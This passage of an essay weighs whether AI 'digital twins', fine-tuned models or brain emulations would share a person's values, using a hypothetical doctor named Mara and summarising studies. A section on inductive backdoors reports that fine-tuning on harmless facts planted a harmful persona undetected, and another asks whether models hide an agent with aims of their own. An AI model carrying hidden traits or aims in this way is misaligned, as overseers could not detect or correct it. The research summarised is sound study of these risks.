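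That is probably right, though these two figures do not prove it. When a forecaster has little information about someone, the best guess is close to the average, so good guesses will vary less than the people do. They will also be closer to each other than to real answers, which contain a lot of noise. Part of what looks like a failure to capture individual differences may therefore be reasonable caution. It is still a failure if the goal is to imitate Mara rather than forecast her answers, because a copy that always gives the cautious answer will seldom be as unusual as she is.

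The second distortion is stereotyping. Twins with the full record were closer to twins made from demographic facts (0.132) than to the people themselves. A twin of Mara might answer largely as a female doctor of her age and income would, even though it had 500 of her own answers.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and income, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance, a pattern Peng and colleagues call representation bias. Park and colleagues later found differences in accuracy by education and income too, but these gaps were no larger than the gaps in how consistently the participants answered. Some groups may be harder to predict partly because their answers change more from one occasion to the next.

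Fourth, the twins leaned towards certain opinions. They were more likely than their originals to say that most people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They also minded less if an algorithm decided whom to hire, and found targeted advertising less intrusive. These are differences in values, or close to it, that don't come from the person. Peng and colleagues suspect they come from the base model, either from its training text or from the later training that makes it a polite assistant.

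The last distortion is hyper-rationality. The twins answered factual questions perfectly, although their originals did not, and they avoided several common errors of judgement. One study tested whether people stick with a preselected option. The twins did not show this tendency in a new version of the experiment but showed it strongly in a famous old version, probably because the base model was trained on text about that version.

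A twin of Mara would therefore be unlikely to leave her pension in the default fund out of inertia. She might be grateful for that, but the twin would replace her mistake with the kind of sensible choice the base model tends to produce. These results give no evidence that it would choose the fund she would have chosen after reading the letter.

People find these errors hard to predict. Peng and colleagues described five of the experiments to 68 respondents, mostly scholars and managers, and asked them to predict the results. The range of their predictions included the true effect among humans in all five experiments but missed the effect among twins in three. Mara would probably find it harder to guess how her twin would misjudge her than how a colleague would.

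### Stronger models and easier questions

Newer models did not fix these problems. Peng and colleagues repeated their test with GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall than GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 did best when it was made less random, which raised the correlation to 0.232 and the accuracy to 0.752.

The results of Park and colleagues with Claude Opus 5.5 look much better. They checked for two of the same distortions in 200 participants. Twins with only demographic facts agreed with a generic model on 75% of survey questions and with the person on 61%, much as in the mega-study. But twins with interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic model on 64% and with the person on 73%. They also agreed with the person slightly more often than with a demographic stereotype. (Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops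 such simulations, which they disclose.)

The choice of questions probably matters more than the newer model. Park and colleagues asked about general social attitudes, and people's attitudes on one subject predict their attitudes on others well. An ordinary statistical program trained on other participants' survey answers was right 72.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as the best twins. A program of the same kind did poorly in the mega-study.

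The choice of base model also made less difference than the records it was given. Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model that anyone can download, was right 69.0% of the time when given the interviews and surveys. Claude Opus 5.5 did 3.8 points better with the same material. With only demographic facts, it did 12.4 points worse.

The German twins support this reading. *Synthetic Personalities* tested three freely available models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 4, on 500 people and 183 questions that the researchers had held back. The best accuracy was 78.8%. The best correlation across people was 0.590, three times the figure in the mega-study, although Peng and colleagues had tried larger commercial models. The panel covers work, family, household equipment and how people spend their time. Many of these answers can be predicted from others, as hours and income often can from a person's job, so a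 twin can get them right without sharing any of the person's values.

The better model has not removed the distortions either. The twins of Park and colleagues still varied less than people did, with 87% of the human spread. In five psychological experiments, they exaggerated the effect of the manipulation by a median factor of 4.9. They were also too consistent. When the researchers ran the twins again, the twins repeated about 95% of their survey answers, compared with 80% for the people they represented.

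If this is right, Mara should worry more about whether her record contains anything like the decision the model is asked to make than about which model the company uses. Her views on taxation probably follow from her other political views, but her choice about her father's treatment may not.

### Values and politics

The 72.8% that Park and colleagues report is largely a result about attitudes, since the General Social Survey covers politics, religion, family and confidence in institutions. On 92 questions related to ideology, the twins with full records had no meaningful lean to the left or right, but their attitudes were more consistent with their overall ideology than the participants' were. The average correlation between an attitude and overall ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 among these twins and 0.57 among twins with only demographic facts.

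Suppose Mara votes for the left and wants more foreign aid, but opposes assisted dying because of something she saw as a young doctor. A twin is more likely than Mara to hold all the opinions that usually go with her vote. It will tend to get her opinions wrong where she disagrees with her own side, and those may well be the opinions she has thought about hardest.

In the mega-study, however, correlations were lower for political outcomes than for others, and lower again where one answer is more respectable than the rest, because the twins seemed biased toward that answer. Correlations were higher for outcomes involving conflict, helping others and personality, but only relative to a low average.

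Evidence about political lean is mixed. DAPLab, a research group at Columbia, says in a summary of its work that richer descriptions of people led to more progressive answers. But that finding may come from a paper in the summary about people a language model invented. Park and colleagues found no such shift when the descriptions came from real people.

The gap is larger for decisions about harm. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) made twins from the Twin-2K-500 records with six models, including Gemma 4, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and three versions of DeepSeek. One task tests for omission bias, the tendency to mind harm one causes more than equal or greater harm one allows. The decision is whether to accept a vaccine that carries some risk of its own. About 45% of people typically refuse it, but the twins' refusal rates ranged from 0.2% to 9.4% across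 the five models for which Zhang and Ma give figures.

Psychologists call the human answer a bias, but for some people it expresses a moral conviction that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. If Mara holds that conviction, it is directly relevant to the treatment that the clinic is offering her father. A twin that accepts nearly every risky intervention with a good average outcome would answer for her without taking it into account. This problem is hard to see from the accuracy scores. Over all 17 tasks, the twins scored between 67.8% and 72.0%, but most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half of the tasks the correlations were no better than random answers might produce.

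Zhang and Ma also tested twins of people who had taken part in a long study during the COVID-19 pandemic. They told the models the date, or described what was happening at the time. This hardly changed how well the twins did for most models. DeepSeek V4-Flash, for example, scored between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever it was told.

### Personality

Twins do better at personality, at least when they have the right sort of evidence. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For twins made from interviews, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 across the five traits of one person and 0.56 across people. The correlation across people is much lower than the participants' retest figure of 0.86, but far higher than the 0.11 for the economic games.

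Zhang and Ma varied what information they gave the twins. The full record gave the best results, and a selection of answers closely related to the five traits did nearly as well. Twins with only demographic facts did worse. Relevance seems to matter more than quantity, which may be why deleting most of an interview worsened the results so little.

They also asked whether the twins' answers fit together as people's answers do. A personality questionnaire has several items for each trait, and some reflect the trait more strongly than others. The twins' items mostly fell into the expected five groups, but in the main test more than half of them differed from people's in how strongly they were tied to their trait, and the tie was often stronger. A person can be sociable and still hate parties, but the twins' answers tended to be more consistent within a trait, much as their politics were more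 consistent than people's.

Ordinary writing may be a poorer source than questionnaires. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* describes a test in which GPT-4, Gemma, Llama 3.1 and Mistral read people's Facebook posts and then filled in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The results were not consistently better than the model's default answers or answers drawn at random from the general pattern in the population, neither of which used any personal text.

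More text did not reliably reduce the errors either. The models did best with people near the middle of each trait. For people at the extremes, their answers often stayed near the average, or they did well at one end and badly at the other. When the researchers gave GPT-4 a person's actual trait scores instead of posts, its answers were fairly consistent with those scores, especially for extraversion and neuroticism. GPT-4 was apparently better at playing a given personality than at inferring one from posts.

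These models are old, and a newer one might read posts better. But Mara's email, which is mostly about work, is more like a collection of posts than a questionnaire.

### Style

Friends can judge things that no questionnaire covers. *Who are you?* describes a game in which a person chats for up to ten minutes with two others, knowing that one is a particular friend and the other is pretending to be that friend. The researchers built a machine player to imitate a member of their team by giving Gemini 1.5 Pro his personality scores, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. A search program also supplied relevant passages from an archive of 434,085 messages he had sent or received over about ten years.

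In ten rounds, the machine and one of the man's friends each impersonated him, and the judge, another friend, picked the machine as the real man seven times. In twenty further rounds, the man played against the machine, and the judges picked him 13 times. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The machine may have been more convincing than his friends and less convincing than the man himself, but a much larger study would be needed to confirm this. Judges did only slightly better than chance even when all three players were human, choosing correctly in 17 of 30 rounds.

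The cues the judges used are more informative than how often they were right. In the all-human games, players mostly mentioned word choice, spelling, punctuation, and how organised and sociable someone seemed. They rarely mentioned values or preferences. The machine's mistakes were also mostly in manner, such as using too many emojis and repeating the man's pet phrases. One judge called the other player incompetent and became suspicious when the player did not object, because the real man would have pushed back.

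The researchers admit that their prompt may have caused some of this, because it told the model to stay on topic. The topics also gave a copy few chances to reveal different values. In one, the players had to work out how to get a baby elephant down from the roof of a skyscraper, a goal that his friends would probably all have shared.

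## Models trained on one person's writings

A company could put Mara's email in a prompt, which leaves the base model unchanged, or train the model further on it, so that the model writes like her even when the email isn't in the prompt. Researchers have trained models this way on a philosopher's works and on one volunteer's private messages. These models' short answers can be hard to tell from the person's own, especially for strangers. It is much less clear whether the models share the person's values, because researchers have mostly measured other things.

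### What the training rewards

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each point gives every possible next token a probability. Fine-tuning on Mara's writing adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens she wrote more probable. The penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it, and training reduces the total penalty over all her text. Developers often train only a small added component, called an adapter, and leave the original weights unchanged. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used an adapter because adjusting all the weights on one person's messages made the model substantially worse.

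The penalty doesn't score values separately from other patterns in the text. Suppose Mara opens 4,000 emails with the word "Right", and training raises the probability of that opening from 2% to 20%. The penalty falls by about 2.3 per email, or 9,200 in total. Suppose she also writes in five emails that the rich should give more to the poor abroad, and training raises the probability of "more" from 30% to 60%. The penalty falls by about 0.7 per email, or 3.5 in total. These numbers are invented, but training does weigh a habit by how often it appears and how badly the model predicted it before, so learning how she opens her emails can easily reduce the penalty more than learning her moral convictions.

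A conviction can still affect much of what a person writes. If Mara's concern for her father affects what she writes about holidays, money and work, a model that represents this concern in some form will predict many of her words better. But a model that represents a collection of separate habits might predict the same words equally well, and the penalty does not favour the concern over the habits.

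Guo and colleagues trained an adapter for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about ten years of a volunteer's private messages, 72,652 in all. They compared it with methods that look up relevant old messages and put them in the prompt. When asked whether big or small cities were more appealing, the volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The model with only the adapter replied that it was a tough question, mentioned something good about both, and asked "What about you?" The reply was suitably brief and casual, but it stated no preference. A model with both the adapter and a memory of old messages replied that small cities were too slow.

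The same pattern held over 60 questions. The adapter helped mainly with everyday chat, while looking up old messages helped mainly with opinions. Combining the two worked best, and people who knew the volunteer ranked the combination's answers above those of the adapter alone in 61% of comparisons. The test covered only one person and one small model, and a larger model might learn opinions better. Still, the result fits what one would expect from the penalty, since a person's way of talking shows in nearly every message and an opinion in only a few.

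### Passing for the person

An early trained twin imitated Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his work on the mind. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on his works. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions, then collected four answers to each from the model without selecting for quality. When asked to identify Dennett's answer among the five, twenty-five experts on his work succeeded 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

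The experts chose one of the machine's answers about half the time, but each question had four machine answers and only one from Dennett. Suppose that the four machine answers were equally convincing and that an expert's choice depended only on how convincing each answer was relative to the others. Then Dennett's answer was about four times as likely to be chosen as any one of the machine's, and an expert choosing between his answer and a single machine answer would have been right about 81% of the time.

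To pass for Dennett's, an answer must use his vocabulary and his kind of example, and take a position he might have taken, whether or not he actually took it. If two of the model's answers said that a robot could have free will and two said that it could not, an expert might find one of each equally plausible, even though they could not both be his view. Even a model that always gave his views on free will might break a promise that he would have kept.

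The results also depend on who judges the answers. Guo and colleagues asked seven people who had known the volunteer for at least three years to rank the volunteer's real answers alongside the machine's. These friends put the real answer first more often than any other. Five strangers who had read only a basic profile significantly preferred the answers of a model that used a memory of old messages but no adapter, which was one of the methods the friends found least convincing. Mara's bank and her father's clinic are more like the strangers than the friends, so their failure to notice anything odd would be weak evidence that her twin resembles her.

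### Measuring traits and values

Some researchers have tried to learn what distinguishes one writer from another without training a separate model for each. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, 2026) represents each person by 128 numbers. A small program turns these into a prefix for the prompt, which works like an instruction made of numbers instead of words. The language model stays fixed. Training chooses the numbers so that the model predicts a person's posts well, and better than it would with someone else's numbers. Without the second requirement, the program might learn a single prefix for everybody.

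They tested the method on 360 people who were not in the training data. The model answered questions as each person, such as what they would do in the first ten minutes of a party where they knew only one guest. A program trained on real people's posts then judged personality from the answers. For the Myers-Briggs types, a popular classification with four either-or categories such as introvert or extravert, the average score on these questions was 0.782. Given one person from each side of a category, the program would put their models in the right order about 78% of the time. When the model was given another person's numbers, the score was 0.468, about what chance would give, so the information did come from the individual.

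The results were much weaker for the five broad traits that psychologists prefer. No method Cho and Cheong tried, including their own, reached a correlation above 0.21 on the people with exact trait scores. They also caution that the scoring program may respond partly to topic or vocabulary, and that traces of a trait in a model's text do not show that the model has the trait. None of the ten main ways in which people's 128 numbers differed was reliably related to a Myers-Briggs category. The numbers could well have recorded style and subject matter first, because the same kind of penalty would favor those.

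They measured traits, not values, so a scrupulous introvert and a callous one could get the same score. *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) also focuses on traits, but its method learns from test answers instead of writing. It adjusts a model's internal activity to fit a person's answers to 120 personality questions, then tests the model on a 300-question version.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh measured people's values with a 57-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. Suppose Mara asks their system whether to take a better job far from her father. A language model rates each value as irrelevant (0), partly relevant (0.5) or clearly relevant (1) to her question. The system then weights each value by multiplying that rating by how far Mara's questionnaire score for the value is above or below her own average. If benevolence is 1.2 above and clearly relevant, achievement is 0.4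 above and clearly relevant, and security is 0.3 below and partly relevant, their weights are 1.2, 0.4 and −0.15. The system would steer its advice towards benevolence and achievement, the two values with the highest weights.

The most effective steering method combined a prompt that named the two values with an adapter for each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained each adapter on pairs of generated answers, one expressing the value and one not. They used no one's letters or messages in training, so two people with the same top values would get the same adapters.

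To check the results, the researchers had another model rate the values expressed in each piece of advice, then compared the ranking of those values with the person's own. The average correlation was 0.13 without personalisation and 0.52 with the best method. Putting the whole value profile in the prompt gave only 0.29, so choosing the relevant values helped. Human readers saw a smaller effect, though they judged only the version that used prompts without adapters. Their ratings of how strongly the advice expressed the chosen values rose from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale.

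The system did worst for people who care most about power, status and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that these values conflict with the model's cautious, helpful tendencies. If so, those tendencies could also make Mara's twin seem more accurate than it is. She cares about other people, and the base model tends to write as if it does too, so the twin might seem to have learned her kindness when that kindness came from the base model. Her preference for the hospital where she trained over more effective charities would be a better test, because a generic model is less likely to show it.

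At least in machine-learning research, there seems to be no study that measures a person's values, trains a model on that person's own traces, and then measures the model's values for comparison. Models of judges or legislators would be a natural place to look for one, since their decisions are public. The nearest studies each lack at least one part:

| Study | What the model learned from | What the researchers compared |
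|---|---|---|
| Schwitzgebel and colleagues | A philosopher's works | How often judges could pick out the real answer |
| Guo and colleagues | One person's private messages | Plausibility to friends and strangers, and overlap in wording |
| Cho and Cheong | Many people's posts and essays | Personality traits |
| *Personality Alignment of Large Language Models* | Answers to a personality test | Answers to a longer personality test |
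| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Generated examples of each value, with people's questionnaire scores | Values expressed in advice |

*Synthetic Personalities* mentions several projects that fine-tune models on survey answers, but they use answers from many people instead of one person's history. Such a model may get better at predicting what people in general will say without becoming a copy of any particular person.

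### Filling in the rest of a person

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training text never mentions. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 208 examples of answering with obsolete 19th-century bird names. Afterwards it often behaved as if it were in the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38 and listed the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. In another experiment, they trained a model to name only Israeli dishes when asked for a dish, and its answers to political questions began to favour Israel.

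They also trained a model on harmless facts about a notorious historical figure, such as his tastes. Each fact was also true of other people. The model still took on his broader persona, including harmful attitudes that the training examples did not express. A developer reading the examples one by one would have found nothing wrong.

Betley and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of probability. How likely a persona is, given some text, depends on two things:

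P(persona | text) ∝ P(text | persona) × P(persona)

The first factor on the right is how probable the text would be if that persona had written it. A modern assistant would almost never give only archaic bird names, while a 19th-century speaker might. But a character who is modern except when naming birds would fit the examples just as well. The second factor is how probable the persona was beforehand. GPT-4.1 had learned from many texts by 19th-century speakers and presumably none by people who belong to the 19th century only when discussing birds, so it adopts the wider 19th-century persona more easily. Betley and colleagues regard this as a partly speculative explanation after the fact, and they have no general theory that predicts what a model will infer from new examples.

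The formula shows why a little data can have a large effect. Suppose a text contains 20 independent details, each twice as probable from one kind of person as from the default assistant. Together, the details are about a million times as probable from that kind of person. Starting odds of 100,000 to 1 against that kind of person would become about 10 to 1 in favour.

For a famous person this may produce a good likeness, because the base model has already learned from biographies of them. Nobody has written a biography of Mara, so a model trained on her email would have to fill in the rest of her character from other people it has read about. The nearest fit might be the selfless doctor of many novels. The model could acquire that character's views on assisted dying or on leaving one's family for work, although Mara has never written about either. This is an extrapolation, since Betley and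 colleagues did not train on private individuals, but it suggests that the twin may not be neutral on subjects missing from her email.

The guess will often be right, but the model, like a prompted twin, is most likely to go wrong where Mara differs from people who otherwise resemble her. A developer can remove misleading text from a twin's prompt and ask again, but a mistaken picture of Mara in the model's weights may affect answers that seem unrelated to her email.

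### Held or performed

If Mara's twin does choose as she would, it might hold her values or only play a character who holds them, like the actress in Yudkowsky's comparison. If the twin has preferences of its own, apart from the character's, they could determine what it does when nobody is asking it to be Mara.

Researchers can investigate this by looking inside models as they switch characters. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, repeatedly gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B a choice between two tasks. They used the choices to score how much each model preferred each task. They then looked for a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores, and called it the preference vector.

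In Gemma, the vector strongly influenced the model's choices, so it did more than represent what the tasks were about. The researchers strengthened it while the model read one task and weakened it while the model read the other. The model then chose a given task anywhere from about 1% to about 99% of the time, depending on the setting. A random vector of the same strength had no effect.

Next they told Gemma to play other characters. The preferences of one, an evil character, had a slight negative correlation (−0.15) with those of the ordinary assistant. The vector's readings during the evil role had a correlation of 0.24 with the evil character's own preferences, whereas a vector that captured only the assistant's preferences should have had a correlation of about −0.15. Changing the vector also moved the choices of all six characters they tested, on average from about 5% to about 95%.

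This gives some support to the view that a character's values are as real as any the model has. An actor playing a miser presumably likes money no more than before, but Gemma seems to have used some of the same internal machinery to form preferences as the assistant and as the villain, and that machinery affected its choices in both roles. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a set of preferences common to all the characters, which one might expect if a single agent were playing them all, and found no clear sign of one. On this view the helpful assistant is also a character, so there may be no truer self behind Mara's twin with different intentions for her bank account. But a correlation of 0.24 leaves most of the evil character's preferences unexplained, and a search for a simple pattern of this kind could miss a hidden agent.

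Other results favour the view that the values are only performed. When Gilg and colleagues added a line such as "you adore cheese" to the prompt, the models' choices and the vector's readings changed to match. Changing one sentence in a ten-sentence biography was often enough to make the related task stand out from 49 others. The models also had to settle conflicts, such as a maths problem about cheese for someone who loves cheese and finds maths tedious, so they were doing more than following an order. But if one sentence can replace a preference, that preference is unlike the values Schwartz describes, which hold across situations.

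These characters all came from prompts, whereas a trained twin's character is in its weights. The evidence on trained characters is mixed. The researchers tested versions of a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, that others had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, loving, poetic and so on. A preference pattern learned from the ordinary model predicted these versions' preferences better than the ordinary model's own preferences did. But with Qwen-3.5-122B and a version of it fine-tuned to be a sadist, neither model's pattern was useful for predicting the other's preferences.

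The Qwen result is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning might have replaced the model's old preferences with new ones, which would be encouraging for a twin trained on a decent person. Or it might have created a separate mechanism for playing the character and left the assistant's preferences available. Gilg and colleagues suggest that larger models may keep their characters' preferences more separate than smaller ones do. They also could not control Qwen's choices with the vector as they had Gemma's, so the method may work less well on Qwen.

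None of these characters copied a real person, and the tasks were mostly requests for text, very different from decisions about a parent's care. The results make it somewhat less plausible that the models tested contain a hidden agent with one fixed set of aims, but they give little reason to think a character's preferences are stable. It is therefore more useful for Mara to distinguish values that depend on the current prompt from values that remain when it changes. Training may help here, because nobody has to remind the twin who it is. But if a clinic's form told the twin to act as a neutral assistant, it could answer for her father as the base model would have.

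## Emulating a person's brain

An emulation of Mara would be a working model of her brain, including whatever in it makes her care about her father, so it would not need a prompt or a collection of emails describing her. An accurate emulation would be more likely to share her values than any twin. But nobody has yet accurately emulated even a worm's brain, and an emulation with the wrong part missing might keep Mara's memories and skills but lose some of her motives.

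### From a brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) describes the steps for emulating a brain. While an animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons. After its death, they preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into sections thousands of times thinner than a sheet of paper, and image each section with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from one section to the next, and people correct its errors. The finished map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. The researchers then build a model by writing rules for how each neuron and connection responds to signals, and adjust the rules until the model's activity matches the recordings. Finally, they connect the model to a simulated or robotic body and give it surroundings to act in.

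*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* divides the work into reading the state of one brain and finding out how its parts function. Only the first problem is entirely about Mara. Recordings from living people cover tiny volumes of brain, so the rules for how each type of neuron behaves would come mostly from animals and other people. Like a twin, an emulation would therefore contain material that isn't specific to Mara, but that material would be biology rather than other people's writing.

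The scan also destroys the brain, so nobody could ask both Mara and the emulation a new question and compare their answers.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the proposal in a 2008 roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. They did not know how much detail an emulation would need, so they estimated the computing power that a human brain would take at several levels. These are some of them:

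| What the program keeps track of | Calculations per second |
|---|---|
| The activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| The firing of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Electrical processes within each neuron | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in the cells | 10^25 |
| The behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

Simulating the chemistry of the brain's cells takes ten million times as much computing power as simulating only the firing of its neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, computer clusters have already simulated nearly as many neurons as a human brain has, but the neurons were simplified. Such a simulation can't reproduce the wiring of a real person's brain, because nobody has mapped a whole human brain.

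### How far researchers have got

The table draws mainly on Zanichelli and colleagues. The neuron counts come from the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Research Report* (2025) and, for the fly, from Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped*.

| Animal | Neurons | Largest detailed map | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Whole nervous system, in several individuals | Crawl in a zigzag towards an attractive chemical |
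| Fruit fly | About 160,000 | Brain and nerve cord | Predict which neurons respond in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Simulate parts of the cortex with inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 mm³ of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Run at nearly full size with simplified neurons, as a feasibility test |

Even in the human sample, people have fully corrected the tracing of only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. A scan of a whole human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

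The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (State of Brain Emulation Report, 2025) shows the cost heading towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that having people correct a mouse brain map would alone cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Software has improved since then, but researchers quoted in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* still expect the mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years.

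Research on the worm C. elegans suggests that a map of a brain's wiring is not enough to emulate it. Biologists published the worm's wiring in 1986, and no program yet reproduces its full range of behaviour. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not contain enough information to simulate a brain. The failure to simulate the worm might only mean that nobody has found the right method, but an experiment provides more direct evidence. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effects across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside their direct connections. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals.

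Another group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the activity of the worms' neurons, without modeling the underlying biology. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. Extending them to about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

### The fly in the sandpit

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and eating beside a display of a simulated brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, said, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

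*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) explains that the company had joined an existing model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simplified neurons, to an existing model of its body. When the virtual fly touched sugar, the program activated the matching sensory neurons and ran the brain model for 15 milliseconds. It then read the activity of a few hand-picked neurons and turned it into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers already trained by other researchers then moved the legs. The model did not include the roughly 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord that control the legs in a real fly.

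Eon's technical account was more careful than its announcement. It called the display of visual activity "somewhat decorative" and warned against treating the work as proof that structure alone can recover all of a fly's behaviour. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg concedes that the company could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. He has also said that uploading comes in levels. The critics' main objection, which applies at any level, is that a short script (if dust, groom; if sugar, eat; otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video, so the video is not evidence that the brain model was doing anything fly-like.

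In *The digital sphinx* (2026), neuroscientists at the University of Washington simulated a fly's body connected to a worm's neural wiring, and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The fly walked convincingly, which suggests that realistic behavior is not enough to show that a brain model is accurate. Reviewers thought this warning important but asked for more controls. For example, the worm's circuits may have supplied a useful rhythm, and the researchers had not tried random wiring in their place. One reviewer asked how anyone could have known that the model was meaningless if it had contained a fly's brain instead of a worm's.

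A company could make the same mistake with a person. If it connected a partial scan of Mara's brain to a language model that already wrote good letters, the letters would be poor evidence that the scan contributed anything.

### Why an emulation has the strongest claim

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one. An accurate emulation would have the memory or report that it had none.

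The same holds for values. An accurate emulation would remember what Mara told her father on the phone. It would consider the clinic's offer as she would, using her knowledge of him and her memories of other patients.

An emulation also avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a builder who copies the whole mechanism does not have to separate Mara's wants from her mistakes. But the emulation inherits those mistakes, including the extra shifts every December. Unlike a record, it could also reconsider. Given the facts and time to think, it would reach roughly the conclusions that Mara would have reached. A separate difficulty is that it might apply them to its own interests instead of hers.

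All of this depends on the emulation being accurate in the respects that matter, and nobody knows which those are.

### What a scan could miss

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2021), in *Everything and More*, points out that a connectome leaves out serotonin, dopamine and many other chemicals that change how neurons work. In the worm, such chemicals can change every neuron and connection. A connectome also leaves out hormones, including those from the adrenal glands and sex organs. Drugs can make people calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without altering their wiring. An emulation built only from the wiring might have Mara's memories of her father but nothing to set how anxious she feels when she phones him.

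Small errors in a brain emulation can add up if they share a cause. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argues that artificial networks still work after people delete connections or add noise, and that brains are probably at least as robust. Another replies that this holds for independent errors. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 equally strong signals. If each is wrong by about 10% at random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is off by about 0.3%. If a missing chemical makes every signal 10% too strong, the total is 10% too strong, and so are the totals in every other neuron that the chemical affects.

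Another weak point is the strength of the connections. Electron microscopes show where neurons meet and how large the contact is, but they show little of the molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects the next. Researchers often fill such gaps by fitting the model to a target. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, took the wiring of their controller from a real fly and used reinforcement learning to make it move a simulated body. This is reasonable engineering, but what the training adds may not match the fly's brain. If a company set the unknown strengths in Mara's emulation by training it to write her emails, the emulation would to that extent be an imitator. Many different settings would probably fit the emails, and with some of them the emulation would not share her concerns.

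The connections in a brain also change as it learns. An emulation of Mara with fixed connections might hold a normal conversation in the morning and have no lasting memory of it by evening. It could not get used to her father's move to a nursing home or change its mind about the charity. If the builders included learning but got its rules slightly wrong, the emulation could start out with her values and then learn different lessons than she would from the same events.

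The most worrying fault for Mara's purposes would be one that removed her motivation but left her abilities intact. Her emulation might still diagnose pneumonia and do her accounts but have no wish to ring her father. Mandelbaum describes thought without motivation as "a spinning wheel connected to nothing". A company with an emulation like that would be tempted to add goals of the company's choosing so that it did some work.

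### Mandelbaum's doubts

Mandelbaum thinks the missing chemicals lead to a philosophical problem. The case for emulation rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. A belief, for example, comes from perception and combines with desires to produce action, and it seems silicon could play that role as well as neurons. Mandelbaum finds this reasonable for beliefs but much less so for experiences, such as seeing green.

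Mandelbaum considers three theories of what makes a mental state conscious. In the first, a state is conscious when the person has a further thought about it. In the second, it is conscious when it is available to many mental processes, such as reasoning and speech. Both theories allow for a conscious emulation. The philosopher Ned Block defends the third, that consciousness requires biological machinery like ours. Mandelbaum doubts one of Block's arguments for this theory and does not claim it is true, but he thinks it may be.

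Chemicals within and between neurons affect the mind, so functionalists have to look for the relevant functions below the level of wiring, perhaps far below it. If functionalism is true, emulation is still possible in principle but needs much more data, and if it required a copy of every molecule, it would be infeasible for a very long time. If the biological theory is true instead, no amount of detail would make an emulation conscious.

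Mandelbaum then connects consciousness to motivation. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires. On many theories, a creature without desires has no beliefs either. Emulations would be "giant calculators" that nobody knew how to motivate. He also doubts that a copy could be you if it lacked your characteristic energy or calm. He recommends scepticism about uploading without claiming that it is impossible.

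His argument about chemistry is convincing against an emulation made from wiring alone. It gives reason to think that a more detailed emulation would be much harder to build, but not that it would lack Mara's motives. The argument about feelings matters less for Mara's plans. An emulation that reproduced every relevant cause and effect in her brain would ring her father whether or not it felt anything. It would care about him in the sense that matters for the bank password, because it would choose its actions by whether they helped him. Someone who hopes to survive death as an emulation has far more reason to worry about whether it feels anything.

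### A mind without a body

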